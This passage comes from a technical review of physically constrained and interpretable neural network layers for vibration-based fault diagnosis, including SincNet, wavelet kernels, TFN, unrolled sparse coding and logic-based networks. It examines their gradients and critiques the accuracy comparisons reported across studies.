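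How does training reach two frequencies that sit inside a formula? For an ordinary kernel, the training program works out how much the loss $L$ would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight separately. SincNet needs the same quantities, but the chain rule combines them:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_2} = \sum_n \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_w[n]}\; 2\,w[n]\cos(2\pi f_2 n), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_1} = -\sum_n \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_w[n]}\; 2\,w[n]\cos(2\pi f_1 n),$$

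where $g_w[n] = g[n]\,w[n]$ is the tapered kernel. The 251 separate gradients collapse into two numbers, so the kernel can change only by moving an edge of its band. Any formula will do, provided that it has a derivative with respect to its parameters.

A SincNet kernel has two parameters however long it is, whereas a free kernel gains a weight with every extra reading.

Ravanelli and Bengio compared SincNet with a network that had the same architecture but an ordinary first layer. On speech from 462 speakers in the TIMIT collection, SincNet misidentified the speaker in 0.85% of test sentences and the other network in 1.65%. On LibriSpeech, with 2,484 speakers, the error rates were 0.96% and 1.00%. SincNet's error rate on TIMIT was about half the other network's, but with three test sentences per speaker, or 1,386 in total, the difference was between about 12 mistakes and 23.

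SincNet also trained faster, needing 1,200 passes through the LibriSpeech data, compared with 1,800 for the free network. In *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet* (2018), the same two researchers added strong noise between 2.0 and 2.5 kHz to a speech recognition task. Both networks had learned to ignore that band by the end of training, so the free network could represent this solution. But SincNet had learned to ignore it after one hour of speech, when the free network had not.

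### WaveletKernelNet: one wavelet, stretched and shifted

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *WaveletKernelNet*, applied the same principle to machine vibration. Every kernel in their first layer is a copy of one "mother" wavelet $\psi$, shifted by $u$ and stretched by $s$:

$$\psi_{u,s}(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\,\psi\!\left(\frac{t-u}{s}\right).$$

Training adjusts only $u$ and $s$. A small $s$ squeezes the wavelet, so that it responds to higher frequencies.

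Li and colleagues tried three mother wavelets. The Morlet wavelet, $C e^{-t^2/2}\cos(5t)$, is a cosine that swells and fades under a bell-shaped outline. The Mexican hat, proportional to $(1-t^2)e^{-t^2/2}$, is a single peak with a dip on either side. The Laplace wavelet starts abruptly and then dies away:

$$\psi(t) = A \exp\!\left(-\frac{\xi}{\sqrt{1-\xi^2}}\,2\pi f t\right)\sin(2\pi f t), \qquad t \ge 0,$$

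where $\xi$ is a damping ratio. This is how a structure rings after a blow, which makes it the natural candidate for a cracked bearing.

The gradients follow from the chain rule again. For the Morlet wavelet, with $z = (t-u)/s$, differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{\partial \psi_{u,s}}{\partial u} = \frac{C}{s^{3/2}}\,e^{-z^2/2}\,(z\cos 5z + 5\sin 5z),$$

$$\frac{\partial \psi_{u,s}}{\partial s} = \frac{C}{s^{3/2}}\,e^{-z^2/2}\left[\left(z^2-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\cos 5z + 5z\sin 5z\right].$$

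The program multiplies each value by the gradient for the corresponding kernel weight, adds up the products, and moves $u$ and $s$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The shift $u$ probably matters little, because a convolutional layer already slides the kernel along the signal, and shifting the wavelet inside the kernel mostly delays the output. Nearly all the useful adaptation therefore has to come from changing $s$.

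The main test used tapered roller bearings at 1,200 revolutions per minute, with six kinds of artificial damage and a healthy state. Li and colleagues recorded two minutes of vibration per state at 96,000 readings per second. They cut the recordings into windows of 1,000 readings and randomly assigned 52,318 to training and 13,083 to testing, so the test windows came from the same recordings as the training windows. A second dataset covered helical gears with six kinds of cracked or worn teeth, at 1,000 to 1,040 revolutions per minute, with 6,748 training windows. The third covered bevel gears in an aircraft turboprop engine, with four states and three speeds. Each speed was a separate experiment with 3,200 training windows.

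Li and colleagues tested the wavelets, a free layer and a layer of plain sine waves, all with the same backbone. The table gives each network's mean accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 training runs on the bearing data.

| First layer | Bearing | Helical gear | Bevel gear, 500 rev/min | Bevel gear, 2,000 rev/min | Bevel gear, 3,900 rev/min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace wavelet | 99.91 | 97.59 | 98.85 | 98.65 | 99.42 |
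| Morlet wavelet | 92.85 | 95.15 | 87.48 | 97.98 | 94.89 |
| Mexican hat | 92.61 | 94.72 | 87.86 | 95.20 | 96.25 |
| Free | 89.59 | 83.45 | 80.58 | 94.58 | 91.97 |
| Sine | 86.72 | 77.21 | 86.41 | 88.92 | 81.49 |

All three wavelets beat the free layer on every test. The sine layer lost to it on four of the five tests, by 3 to 10 points, and beat it only on the bevel gears at the lowest speed. So a physical kernel with the wrong shape can lower accuracy on the training machine.

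The sine layer differs from SincNet, despite the similar name. Each sine kernel is a steady tone cut off abruptly at both ends, while a SincNet kernel passes a band of frequencies whose width the network learns. Li and colleagues did not test SincNet, which has done well in other researchers' tests on vibration data.

### Does the shape of the kernel explain the results?

Li and colleagues explain the ranking by how closely each kernel resembles the signal. Damage produces impulses, which the Laplace wavelet resembles and a steady sine does not. A small calculation shows what such a mismatch could cost. Suppose the ringing after a blow goes through many cycles while its envelope decays as $a(t) = e^{-t/\tau}$, and the kernel oscillates in step with it under an envelope $k(t)$. The share of the ringing's energy that the kernel captures is

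$$\frac{\left(\int a(t)\,k(t)\,dt\right)^2}{\int a(t)^2\,dt\;\int k(t)^2\,dt}.$$

A Laplace wavelet with the right damping captures 100% of the energy in a fault's ringing. The best wavelet with a bell-shaped envelope, such as a Morlet wavelet, captures about 80%. A steady sine lasting four decay times captures 48%, because for most of its length the ringing has faded and only noise remains.

This fits the order in the table, but the resemblance to a decaying ring can't fully explain the results on the bearing data. The kernels were only 16 readings long, or 0.17 milliseconds at 96,000 readings per second. Tom's report gives the natural frequencies of bearing parts as 2 to 8 kHz. At those frequencies, a kernel holds between a third of a cycle and one and a third cycles, so it can't hold a ring that dies away over many cycles.

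The number of parameters explains even less. The free network has 46,801 parameters, of which 1,700 are in the first layer (100 kernels of 16 weights, plus 100 constants). The wavelet layer has 200, so the constraint removes 1,500 parameters, or 3.2% of the total. It doesn't affect the 30,840 parameters in a single later layer. Sine kernels are also constrained, and they mostly did worse than free ones.

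The spread between training runs is a better clue. Li and colleagues report a variance in accuracy of 0.041 on the bearings and 0.081 on the helical gears for the free network, and zero to three decimals for the three wavelet networks. These figures make sense only if accuracy is measured as a fraction. If it were measured in percentage points, the wavelet runs would have agreed to within a few hundredths of a point, which is implausibly close. The free network's standard deviation is then 20 percentage points on the bearings and 28 on the gears.

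Spreads that wide usually come from a few failed runs. On the helical gears, three runs at chance accuracy (one in seven, or about 14%) and 17 at about 96% would give almost exactly the published mean and variance. On the bearings, one or two failures out of 20 would explain the result if the other runs scored between 94 and 98%. If so, a typical run with free kernels did better than the Morlet and Mexican hat networks on both datasets, but still worse than the Laplace network.

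Li and colleagues did not publish the individual runs, so this remains an inference, though it is consistent with SincNet's results on noisy speech, where the free network found the solution late in training. If it is right, much of the apparent gain in accuracy comes from more reliable training. This is useful, but an engineer could get much of the same benefit by training a free network several times and discarding the failed runs.

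### TFN: the strength of each frequency at each moment

The output of a real-valued wavelet kernel swings between positive and negative as the ringing moves in and out of step with the kernel. In *TFN* (Time-Frequency Network), Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed a layer that removes this swing and outputs only the strength of each frequency at each moment.

Each of its kernels is complex, which in practice means a pair of ordinary kernels: a cosine and a sine of the same frequency under the same bell-shaped envelope. The simplest version is

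$$\psi_f[n] = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{\sigma K}\right)^2\right) e^{j2\pi f n}, \qquad 0 \le f \le 0.5,$$

where $j$ is the imaginary unit, $K$ is the number of kernels in the layer and $\sigma = 0.52$. Only the frequency $f$ is learned. Two other versions add a term that lets the frequency rise or fall within the kernel (a chirplet), or stretch a complex Morlet wavelet by a learned scale. The layer convolves the signal $x$ with both halves of the pair and takes the modulus:

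$$h = \sqrt{h_{\text{re}}^2 + h_{\text{im}}^2}, \qquad h_{\text{re}} = \mathrm{Re}(\psi_f) * x, \quad h_{\text{im}} = \mathrm{Im}(\psi_f) * x.$$

If the signal contains a tone of amplitude $a$ and phase $\varphi$ at the kernel's frequency, the cosine half of the kernel gives an output proportional to $a\sin\varphi$ and the sine half gives one proportional to $a\cos\varphi$, so both outputs depend on the phase. Their modulus is proportional to $a$ alone, since $\sin^2\varphi + \cos^2\varphi = 1$. This is much like computing an envelope with the Hilbert transform, and TFN's layer does it separately in every frequency band. The result discards the phase but keeps the timing of the impacts, which a diagnosis may need.

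The modulus adds one step to the chain rule. Differentiating the kernel gives $\partial\psi_f[n]/\partial f = j2\pi n\,\psi_f[n]$, and so

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial f} = \frac{1}{h}\left[h_{\text{re}}\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Re}(\psi_f)}{\partial f} * x\right) + h_{\text{im}}\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Im}(\psi_f)}{\partial f} * x\right)\right].$$

Multiplying this by $\partial L/\partial h$ and summing over the positions in the window gives the gradient for $f$. At each position, the half with the larger output influences the update more.

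WaveletKernelNet replaces the first layer of a network, whereas TFN adds a layer in front of a complete backbone with four convolutional layers. TFN might therefore beat the bare backbone simply because it is deeper, so Chen and colleagues included a control with an extra layer of ordinary, randomly initialised kernels. They also tested SincNet layers, WaveletKernelNet's Morlet and Laplace kernels, and W-CNN, an earlier design whose kernels start as wavelets but whose weights can all change in training.

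### What TFN gained, and from what

The most informative of the three datasets comes from an aerospace bearing in a flywheel. It has five states and 5,000 windows. Chen and colleagues trained on 60% of the windows and added random noise as strong as the signal to make the task harder. The backbone alone reached 87.3% accuracy, and an extra free layer raised this to about 93%. With 128 kernels each, SincNet reached 96.7% and the simplest TFN reached 98.3%.

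TFN gained 11 points over the backbone, but nearly 6 of them came from adding a layer, even with free kernels. The remaining 5 can't all be attributed to the kernels' physical shape, because TFN's layer also computes a modulus and the free layer does not. Chen and colleagues did not test a layer of free kernel pairs followed by the same modulus, which would have separated the two effects. SincNet has no modulus, so its lead of nearly 4 points over the free layer is a cleaner estimate of what a physical shape contributed on this dataset.

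On the planetary gearbox data, with the same level of added noise, the backbone alone scored 97.8% on five gearbox states, so the physical layers could improve on that only slightly. On the CWRU bearings, Chen and colleagues used recordings made at 48,000 readings per second, because most networks score near 100% on those made at 12,000. The backbone and the free control did worst. SincNet, WaveletKernelNet's kernels and W-CNN did much better, and TFN came close to 100% with 64 or 128 kernels.

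W-CNN, which ranked in the middle, has no constraint once training begins, so its improvement on CWRU must come largely from a better starting point. A physical layer also starts from sensible shapes, so comparing it with randomly initialised kernels measures the benefit of that start together with the effect of the constraint. On the flywheel data, however, the benefit of a good start was small, with W-CNN about level with the free control or slightly ahead.

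The CWRU results also weaken the case that the Laplace wavelet best matches bearing damage. During training, the network with Laplace kernels lagged behind those with Morlet and SincNet kernels, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite on their own bearings. The best kernel may depend on the sampling rate, the kernel length and the rig as much as on the physics of an impact.

Accuracy also depended on the number of kernels, which Chen and colleagues varied from 16 to 128. With 16, TFN was no better on CWRU than the other physical layers. Its lead appeared with more kernels and levelled off at 64. On the gearbox, 32 kernels were enough. This agrees with the previous section's argument about information, since a few narrow filters leave gaps in the frequency range. But the experiment changed the length of the kernels along with their number. By the formula above, they grow from 31 readings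 with 16 kernels to 255 with 128, which also makes the filters more selective.

The physical layer improved accuracy less when the backbone was stronger. On CWRU at the highest load, TFN's Morlet version raised accuracy from 90.0 to 99.0% for the small LeNet, from 97.3 to 99.9% for the larger AlexNet, and from 97.7 to nearly 100% for ResNet, the deepest of the three. This experiment had no control with an extra free layer, so some of LeNet's gain may again come from added depth.

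Physical kernels slow training. Training took about 22 seconds for the backbone or the free control, about 350 for SincNet and WaveletKernelNet with 128 kernels, and about 400 for TFN. Learning in fewer passes through the data therefore did not shorten training time. The extra time is needed because the program has to rebuild the kernels from their formulas at every step. Once training ends, the kernels are fixed lists of numbers, so a monitoring system can run them like ordinary ones.

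### Learning from a few windows

According to the theory, a constraint should help most when training data are scarce. Chen and colleagues tested this on CWRU by training with 5 to 300 windows per class. With five, the TFN versions reached about 75% accuracy, while every other network stayed below 65%. With 50, TFN was close to 100% and led by about 5 points, and with 300 it led by 1 or 2 points.

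The gap shrinks with more data, as it did in the toy problem with the two kernels, but it does not reverse. Either the TFN kernels have negligible approximation error on CWRU, or 300 windows per class are too few to reveal it. The gap is largest with five windows per class, but short training also favoured TFN there, because it learns in fewer passes through the data. Chen and colleagues gave smaller training sets more passes but capped the number at 300, so with five windows per class the networks got a tenth of the total training that they got with 50 or more.

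Shang et al. (2023) compared networks that shared one backbone, using only 512 training windows from five bearings that had run to failure, with each bearing as its own class. They added noise at five levels, up to about two and a half times the power of the signal. Every network lost accuracy as the noise increased, but SincNet and the networks with Laplace and Morlet kernels lost comparatively little. Shang et al. concluded that signal-processing methods help a network extract more representative features. They did not say the same of the network with Mexican hat kernels.

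Few-shot learning is a harsher test because the network sees only one or a few labelled examples of each fault before classifying new signals. *LWCNet* (Hu, Xu and Du, 2026) tested this on 13 classes from the Paderborn data, using macro-F1. This is the average over classes of F1, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that were right. The network scored 84.13% with a wavelet layer and 82.47% with a standard convolution in its place.

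That difference is weak evidence about the effect of physical constraints, because each kernel is only three readings long and has three learned parameters (scale, shift and amplitude), as many as an ordinary kernel of that length has weights. The layer also contains an attention mechanism that weights the kernels differently for each signal, which the standard convolution lacks. And although Hu and colleagues call their kernel a Laplace wavelet, their formula is that of the Mexican hat, so the result isn't evidence about the decaying shape that did so well for Li and colleagues.

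### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *A Knowledge-Guide Data-Driven Model with Selective Wavelet Kernel Fusion Neural Network*, Zhuang, Ren and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the WaveletKernelNet experiment. They used two public datasets, one from Southeast University in China with five gear conditions, and one from the equipment maker SpectraQuest with seven bearing conditions, including three severities of damage on each ring. They split the windows at random and trained every network with the same settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last row is a deep free network from their main comparison.

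| Network | Gears | Bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, free kernels | 89.19 | 83.17 |
| Small network, sine kernels | 92.35 | 88.65 |
| Small network, Mexican hat kernels | 93.66 | 90.09 |
| Small network, Laplace kernels | 98.20 | 97.29 |
| ResNet, free kernels | 98.45 | 97.32 |

The Laplace wavelet again ranks first among the kernels, by a wide margin. The sine kernels lowered accuracy in most of Li and colleagues' 2019 tests, but here they beat the free layer on both datasets. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to periodic components in the vibration, which a sine matches. How well a kernel fits therefore depends on the dataset.

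The ResNet row shows that a deeper network with no physical kernels equals the small network with Laplace kernels. The wavelets made up for a weak backbone, but only to an accuracy that a network without them also reached. The size of the gain over the weak backbone is uncertain, because the plain network scored 85.39% on the bearing data in the main comparison, two points more than in the table above, and Zhuang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Using identical settings for every network may also skew the comparison, since a learning rate that suits wavelet kernels may not suit free ones.

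Other recent results agree but test different designs. *Rolling Based on Multi-Source Time–Frequency Feature Fusion* reports that wavelet convolution raised the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet from 91.86% to 95.76% on Paderborn data. That layer splits the signal into several frequency bands instead of stretching one wavelet by a learned factor.

*SincDPNet* (2026), which recognises bathroom activities from sound, includes a matched control that most vibration papers lack. Macro-F1 was 0.651 with learned SincNet filters, 0.644 with the same filters frozen at their starting values, and 0.615 with a matched free layer. The advantage of learned SincNet filters over free ones is tentative, because the gap of 0.036 is smaller than the variation of about 0.05 between random seeds in the same set of experiments. Freezing the filters lowered macro-F1 by only 0.007, which suggests that any benefit came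 from the band-pass shape and hardly at all from learning the cut-off frequencies.

It is hard to find a later paper that reports a clear loss of accuracy from wavelet or SincNet kernels. Biswas, Mamun and colleagues (2025) come closest to a null result. In *Interpretable CNN models for computationally efficient bearing fault diagnosis*, they put learnable sinc and Gaussian filters in the first layer and describe performance as similar to that of benchmark methods, even with limited training data. Researchers who invent a layer and find that it lowers accuracy have little reason to publish, so the shortage of reported losses is weaker evidence that these kernels are harmless than the number of papers suggests. Li and colleagues did report a loss with sine kernels, but they included them as a baseline for the wavelets to outperform.

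## Does the cost grow when more of the network is made interpretable?

Performance losses should become more likely as the interpretable part grows, because fewer unconstrained layers remain to compensate for a poor choice of formula. Published results loosely follow this pattern. Networks with an interpretable layer at each end and unconstrained layers between them mostly do as well as ordinary networks or better, while a network that expresses its diagnosis in logical formulas scored one to two points below the best baselines. But the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because these networks were compared with very different baselines.

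### Turning an algorithm into layers

Algorithm unrolling builds a network by turning each repetition of a known algorithm into a layer. A common starting point is sparse coding, which describes a signal $x$ as a sum of a few waveforms from a list. The waveforms form the columns of a matrix $D$, called the dictionary, and the vector $z$ holds the strength of each one. Sparse coding looks for the strengths that minimise

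$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term measures what the waveforms fail to reproduce, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, solves the problem by repeating one step:

$$z_{k+1} = S_\theta\big(z_k + \eta D^{\top}(x - Dz_k)\big), \qquad S_\theta(v) = \mathrm{sign}(v)\max(|v| - \theta,\, 0),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta = \eta\lambda$. The step compares the unexplained remainder of the signal with every waveform, raises the strengths of those that match, and then pulls every strength towards zero by $\theta$. Strengths smaller than $\theta$ become exactly zero.

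In a small example, the signal has two readings, $x = (2.0,\ 0.1)$, and the two waveforms are $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.2$. The strengths start at zero, so the whole signal is unexplained, and its matches with the waveforms are 2.0 and 1.28. The step size halves these to 1.0 and 0.64, and the threshold reduces them to strengths of 0.80 and 0.44. The second repetition gives 1.07 and 0.42. The second waveform only looked useful because it overlaps with the first, and its strength reaches zero at the ninth repetition.

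Multiplying out the brackets shows why this is already almost a neural network:

$$z_{k+1} = S_\theta(Wx + Vz_k), \qquad W = \eta D^{\top}, \quad V = I - \eta D^{\top}D.$$

Each repetition applies two sets of weights and a simple nonlinear function, like an ordinary layer, but it also receives the original signal. Training adjusts the waveforms in $D$, the step size and the thresholds, but not the order of the operations, the form of $S_\theta$ or the link between $W$ and $V$. Because training can tune the thresholds to the task, a few layers may replace many repetitions. But a short network may also keep waveforms that the full algorithm would discard. In the example, the second waveform still has a strength of 0.33 after three repetitions.

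For vibration signals, designers usually let each waveform start anywhere in the window, which turns the matrix products into convolutions. An engineer can then see the shape of each learned waveform and when it occurs. If one looks like a decaying oscillation and recurs every 13 milliseconds, the engineer can compare that interval with the fault frequencies.

It may be difficult to keep every part of an unrolled network interpretable. In *A Neural-Symbolic Network for Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings*, Tian, Cui and Chen (2024) describe ResCISTA-Net, an unrolled network by Rao, Zeng and Cheng with a residual block added at its input. If that block is unconstrained, the learned waveforms describe the block's output rather than the vibration itself. Tian and colleagues also list ResCISTA-Net as less accurate than their own logic-based network. Both designs are interpretable,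 so this comparison can't show how much accuracy unrolling loses relative to an unconstrained network.

### Stacked wavelets and built-in noise removal

*WPConvNet* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the wavelet constraint from the first layer to every convolutional layer. The network is based on wavelet packet decomposition, which passes a signal through a low-pass and a high-pass filter, keeps every second value of each output, and then splits both halves again in the same way. Three rounds give eight frequency bands, each 750 Hz wide for a signal with 12,000 readings per second. The standard procedure, Mallat's algorithm, is a cascade of convolutions, so it maps directly onto a convolutional network. Each layer of *WPConvNet* is a wavelet transform with learnable filters, and a user can work out which frequencies every channel carries at every depth.

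In the textbook case of orthogonal wavelets, a low-pass filter $h$ of length $L$ and its high-pass partner $g$ satisfy

$$\sum_n h[n] = \sqrt{2}, \qquad \sum_n h[n]\,h[n+2k] = \begin{cases}1 & k = 0\\ 0 & k \neq 0\end{cases}, \qquad g[n] = (-1)^n h[L-1-n].$$

These conditions reduce the number of adjustable parameters in a pair of length-eight kernels from 16 to three. The transform is still invertible, so even a deep stack of such layers preserves all the information in the signal. But the constraints can limit how the network mixes that information, because a strict wavelet tree keeps the bands separate until the classifier, whereas a free convolutional layer can combine any of its input channels.

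The activation function does discard information by design. Li, Li and colleagues use the same soft threshold $S_\theta$ as sparse coding and learn its level from an estimate of the noise. A classical rule sets the threshold at $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ is the number of values. For 1,024 values, this is 3.7 standard deviations. A threshold this high removes almost all random noise, but it also removes faint impacts.

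On two bearing datasets, *WPConvNet* was more robust to noise than other diagnostic models. Its soft-threshold activation, which removes noise, could explain this without the wavelet constraint, because an unconstrained network can use the same activation. Separating the two effects would require a control with that activation and unconstrained kernels. A soft threshold works well against random noise spread evenly over the frequency bands, but much less well against impacts from a neighbouring machine.

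### Networks of named operations

The classifier at the end of a wavelet tree can still be an ordinary network. Qi Li and colleagues make more of the network interpretable in two designs, the Deep Expert Network and the design in *Transparent Information Fusion Network* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The second combines several sources of bearing data, and its "neural-symbolic nodes" organise themselves during training.

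In general, such a network replaces weights that are hard to interpret with a set of known operations, such as a band-pass filter, an envelope or a Fourier transform. Each node gives every operation a learned score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted mixture of the operations' results. A user who follows the largest weights from sensor to label may find a sequence like "filter, take the envelope, take the spectrum, compare the peaks".

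The mixture of operations is a likely source of hidden accuracy loss. If three operations score 2, 0 and 0, the usual softmax conversion gives the first a weight of 79% and each of the others 11%. Reading the node as only the first operation, such as "take the envelope", ignores the other two, which carry about a fifth of the weight. Deleting them makes the reading exact but changes the network's output, so accuracy should be measured after the deletion. The menu of operations also limits accuracy, because if it lacks one that the diagnosis needs, no free layer can supply it.

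### A diagnosis written as a formula

The temporal logic network of Tian and colleagues turns a window of vibration into statements about what happens and when. Its first layer has 16 Laplace wavelets, the decaying shapes that did best in the earlier tests of physical kernels. For the output $y$ of each wavelet, the network learns a threshold $c$ and forms statements such as "$y$ is at least $c$". Each statement gets a score, here $y - c$, which is positive when the statement is true and increases as $y$ rises further above $c$.

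The scores make it possible to evaluate logical statements numerically. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the output is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at three successive moments, giving scores of −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. "At some point" takes the highest score, 0.5, which is positive, so it is true. "Always" takes the lowest, −0.2, so it is false. Similarly, "and" takes the lowest score of its parts and "or" takes the highest. Highest and lowest values are awkward for training, so Tian and colleagues replace most of them with weighted means. Another operator expresses that one event follows another within a set time.

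Some parts of the network are not logical. An autoencoder, which compresses its input and expands it again, finds the periods when the statements matter, and a classifier converts the final formula scores into a label.

On the CWRU bearings, the formula for inner-ring damage requires the output of filter 3 to reach 0.1289 at some point between 7.8 and 17.8 milliseconds, and the output of filter 13 to reach 0.8452 between 20.6 and 22.6 milliseconds. The formula is easy to understand but physically odd, because the times count from the start of the window, and a sliding window can start anywhere between two blows. If the blows come 8 milliseconds apart, as they do for inner-ring damage on the Paderborn example bearing, a 2-millisecond interval would contain the start of a blow in only about a quarter of windows.

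Tian and colleagues' network classified ten bearing states with 97.73% accuracy, 2.27 points below the best rival in their comparison. They used a single load and speed, with 80% of the windows for training and 20% for testing, which is about the easiest split available. On the MFPT bearing dataset, which has three states, their network scored 98.86%, 1.04 points below the best rival.

Neither gap isolates the effect of interpretable structure on performance. The figures for the competing methods seem to come from their own papers, with different inputs and possibly different data splits. In the MFPT test, the load alone also identifies the class, which could have helped every method. Tian and colleagues used healthy recordings made at a load of 270 pounds, inner-ring fault recordings at 50 pounds and outer-ring fault recordings at 300 pounds. The healthy recordings also have twice as many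 readings per second as the faulty ones, and Tian and colleagues mention no resampling.

Tian and colleagues got a more useful result on their own test rig, where the recordings were noisier and covered four speeds between 1,150 and 1,240 revolutions per minute. The network reached only 85.62% accuracy on raw vibration signals. They then filtered the signals, fed the network the resulting power spectra, and removed both the wavelet layer and the operator for successive events. Accuracy rose to 100%. The new formulas are just as readable. For example, the formula for outer-ring damage requires the power density between 1,667 and 1,745 Hz to stay above a threshold.

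So on that rig, the loss came from an unsuitable constraint rather than from interpretability itself. Tian and colleagues suspect that the peaks fall at different times even in windows of the same class. Using a power spectrum largely removes this problem, because it does not depend on where the window starts. But they report no results for an unconstrained network on this rig, and such a network might also have struggled with the raw signals. The filtering may also account for some of the improvement.

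SRIS Laboratory's *Interpretable Fault Diagnosis* page lists a 2025 successor by Gang Chen and Guangming Dong, the Sparse Temporal Logic Network. It keeps the wavelets and logic and adds sparse attention, which selects a few relevant parts of the input.

Hand-written rules are even more transparent than learned formulas, and have been judged more harshly. In *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, Hamilton and Ali (2025) review five years of research and conclude that traditional systems based on rules, logic or first principles have poor accuracy and raise many false alarms. Their conclusion is a judgement across many industries rather than the result of a matched experiment. The readable rule that Decker and colleagues tested fits this conclusion at the training speed but not at the lower speed.

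### Rules that act only during training

Logic can also guide a network without limiting what it can compute. *Rule guided transformers for dynamic knowledge adaptation in rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (Hogea, Onchiş and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small transformer, a type of network that weighs every part of its input against the others, and adds rules during training. Each rule has the form "a window similar to this typical one has the same fault". The system creates these rules itself, merges those that overlap and drops those that stop being useful.

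Training can use such a rule because fuzzy logic gives it a degree of truth. In one common version, the statement "if A then B" has the truth value $1 - a + ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values of A and B. Suppose a window is similar to a typical inner-ring fault to a degree of 0.9, and the network gives that fault a probability of 0.6. The rule then has a truth value of 0.64. Raising the probability to 0.95 raises the truth value to about 0.96, so training pushes the network towards the higher probability.

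The network shows users the typical windows that support each prediction. It averaged 94.01% accuracy on a drivetrain simulator with several speeds and loads, compared with 88.20% for the baseline. On a second dataset, of gear faults, it also beat a strong transformer, with a macro-F1 of 0.939.

These gains are poor evidence that a network can be made transparent without losing accuracy or the ability to generalise, because the calculation behind each diagnosis remains as opaque as in the plain transformer. The rules are used only during training, where they work like an extra term in the loss and may improve generalisation. The trained network can still represent every function that the plain transformer can, and Hogea and colleagues note that it runs just as fast.

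### Two interpretable ends and a free middle

Chapter 6 of Chen's thesis comes closest to adding interpretability in steps. It compares four versions of the same network: the free backbone, the backbone with TFN's time-frequency layer in front, the backbone with a prototype layer at the end, and a joint network with both layers. Chen made this comparison with three backbones: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has only fully connected layers; a convolutional network; and a BiLSTM, which processes the signal in order, both forwards and backwards.

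The data came from a 300 kW test rig with a planetary gearbox, in which several small gears circle a central one. Chen gave the gears seven kinds of artificial damage (cracks, pits and wear) and recorded two minutes of vibration for each kind and for the healthy gearbox. The input shaft always turned at 2,400 revolutions per minute.

Chen first added noise at levels from 20 decibels below the signal to 30 decibels above it. The joint network was the most accurate at every level, whichever backbone it used. The approximate accuracies below are for noise as strong as the signal and only five training windows per class. Guessing would give 12.5%.

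| Backbone | Alone | Joint network |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | Below 20% | 45% |
| Convolutional | 40% | 65% |
| BiLSTM | 40% | 75% |

Chen concludes from these results that the constraints are no cause for concern. The gains are large, but the joint network has advantages besides its constraints. It receives both the waveform and its spectrum, and each goes through its own feature extractor before a layer combines them, so the joint network has roughly two backbones where the plain version has one. It also learns to reconstruct the spectrum, which adds a training signal.

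The thesis doesn't specify the input of the plain backbones. If they received only the waveform, the spectrum alone could explain much of the gain in noise. Suppose a signal is a pure tone and $\rho$ is its power divided by that of random noise. In the spectrum of $N$ readings, the tone's peak stands above the typical noise level by a factor of

$$\frac{(AN/2)^2}{N\sigma^2} = \frac{N}{2}\,\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{A^2/2}{\sigma^2},$$

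where $A$ is the amplitude of the tone and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Chen used windows of 5,000 readings, so the factor is 2,500 when the tone and the noise are equally strong. Even if the noise has a thousand times the power of the tone, the peak is still 2.5 times the noise level. The gearbox signals suit this well, because the differences between classes lie mainly in steady tones at multiples of the rate at which the gear teeth mesh. A free network with two extractors and both inputs would have been a fairer rival.

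The test windows probably also shared readings with the training windows. Two minutes at 20,000 readings per second yields only 480 separate windows of 5,000 readings. Chen used 800 per class, so neighbouring windows must overlap, by about 40% if evenly spaced. If Chen randomly assigned 60% of the windows to training, as in the thesis's other experiments with this setup, about 84% of test windows shared readings with at least one training window. The overlap helps all four networks, so it doesn't obviously favour the joint one. But it rewards memorisation, so a constraint that harms generalisation to new recordings could go unnoticed.

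An earlier chapter of the thesis has a better-matched comparison for the decision layer. It uses spectra in 11 classes from another gearbox rig, with noise added and part of each spectrum blanked out. Chen put a prototype layer on a convolutional network and on an autoencoder. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Undisturbed | Noise 0.1, 100 values blanked | Noise 0.2, 100 values blanked | Noise 0.2, 200 values blanked |
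|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98.65 | 96.23 | 89.01 | 87.45 |
| Convolutional with prototypes | 99.52 | 98.76 | 94.57 | 93.60 |
| Autoencoder | 100.00 | 98.89 | 95.63 | 94.63 |
| Autoencoder with prototypes | 99.98 | 99.31 | 95.41 | 94.81 |

The prototype layer raised the convolutional network's accuracy at every level of disturbance. With the stronger autoencoder, it raised accuracy twice and lowered it twice, for an average gain of 0.08 percentage points, or about half a window in a test set of 627. The layer neither helped nor harmed the stronger network, just as physical kernels added little accuracy to strong backbones.

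A prototype layer should be harmless here because, as Chen shows algebraically, it is equivalent to an ordinary linear layer when distances are squared. An adaptable network in front of it therefore loses almost nothing. But on speeds and loads absent from training, adding prototypes to the convolutional network lowered its average accuracy from 69.97% to 59.26%, so such constraints are not safe in general.

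Adding the second interpretable part also made the first less informative. When the time-frequency layer is the only interpretable part, all information passes through it, and its filters respond to many multiples of the meshing rate. In the joint network, the spectrum bypasses that layer, and the filters concentrate on two or three multiples, which Chen considers a clearer reading. But a separate analysis found that the joint network also relied on the meshing rate itself and its ninth multiple to recognise a healthy gearbox, and the filters show little sign of either.

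### Weak rivals and unpublished losses

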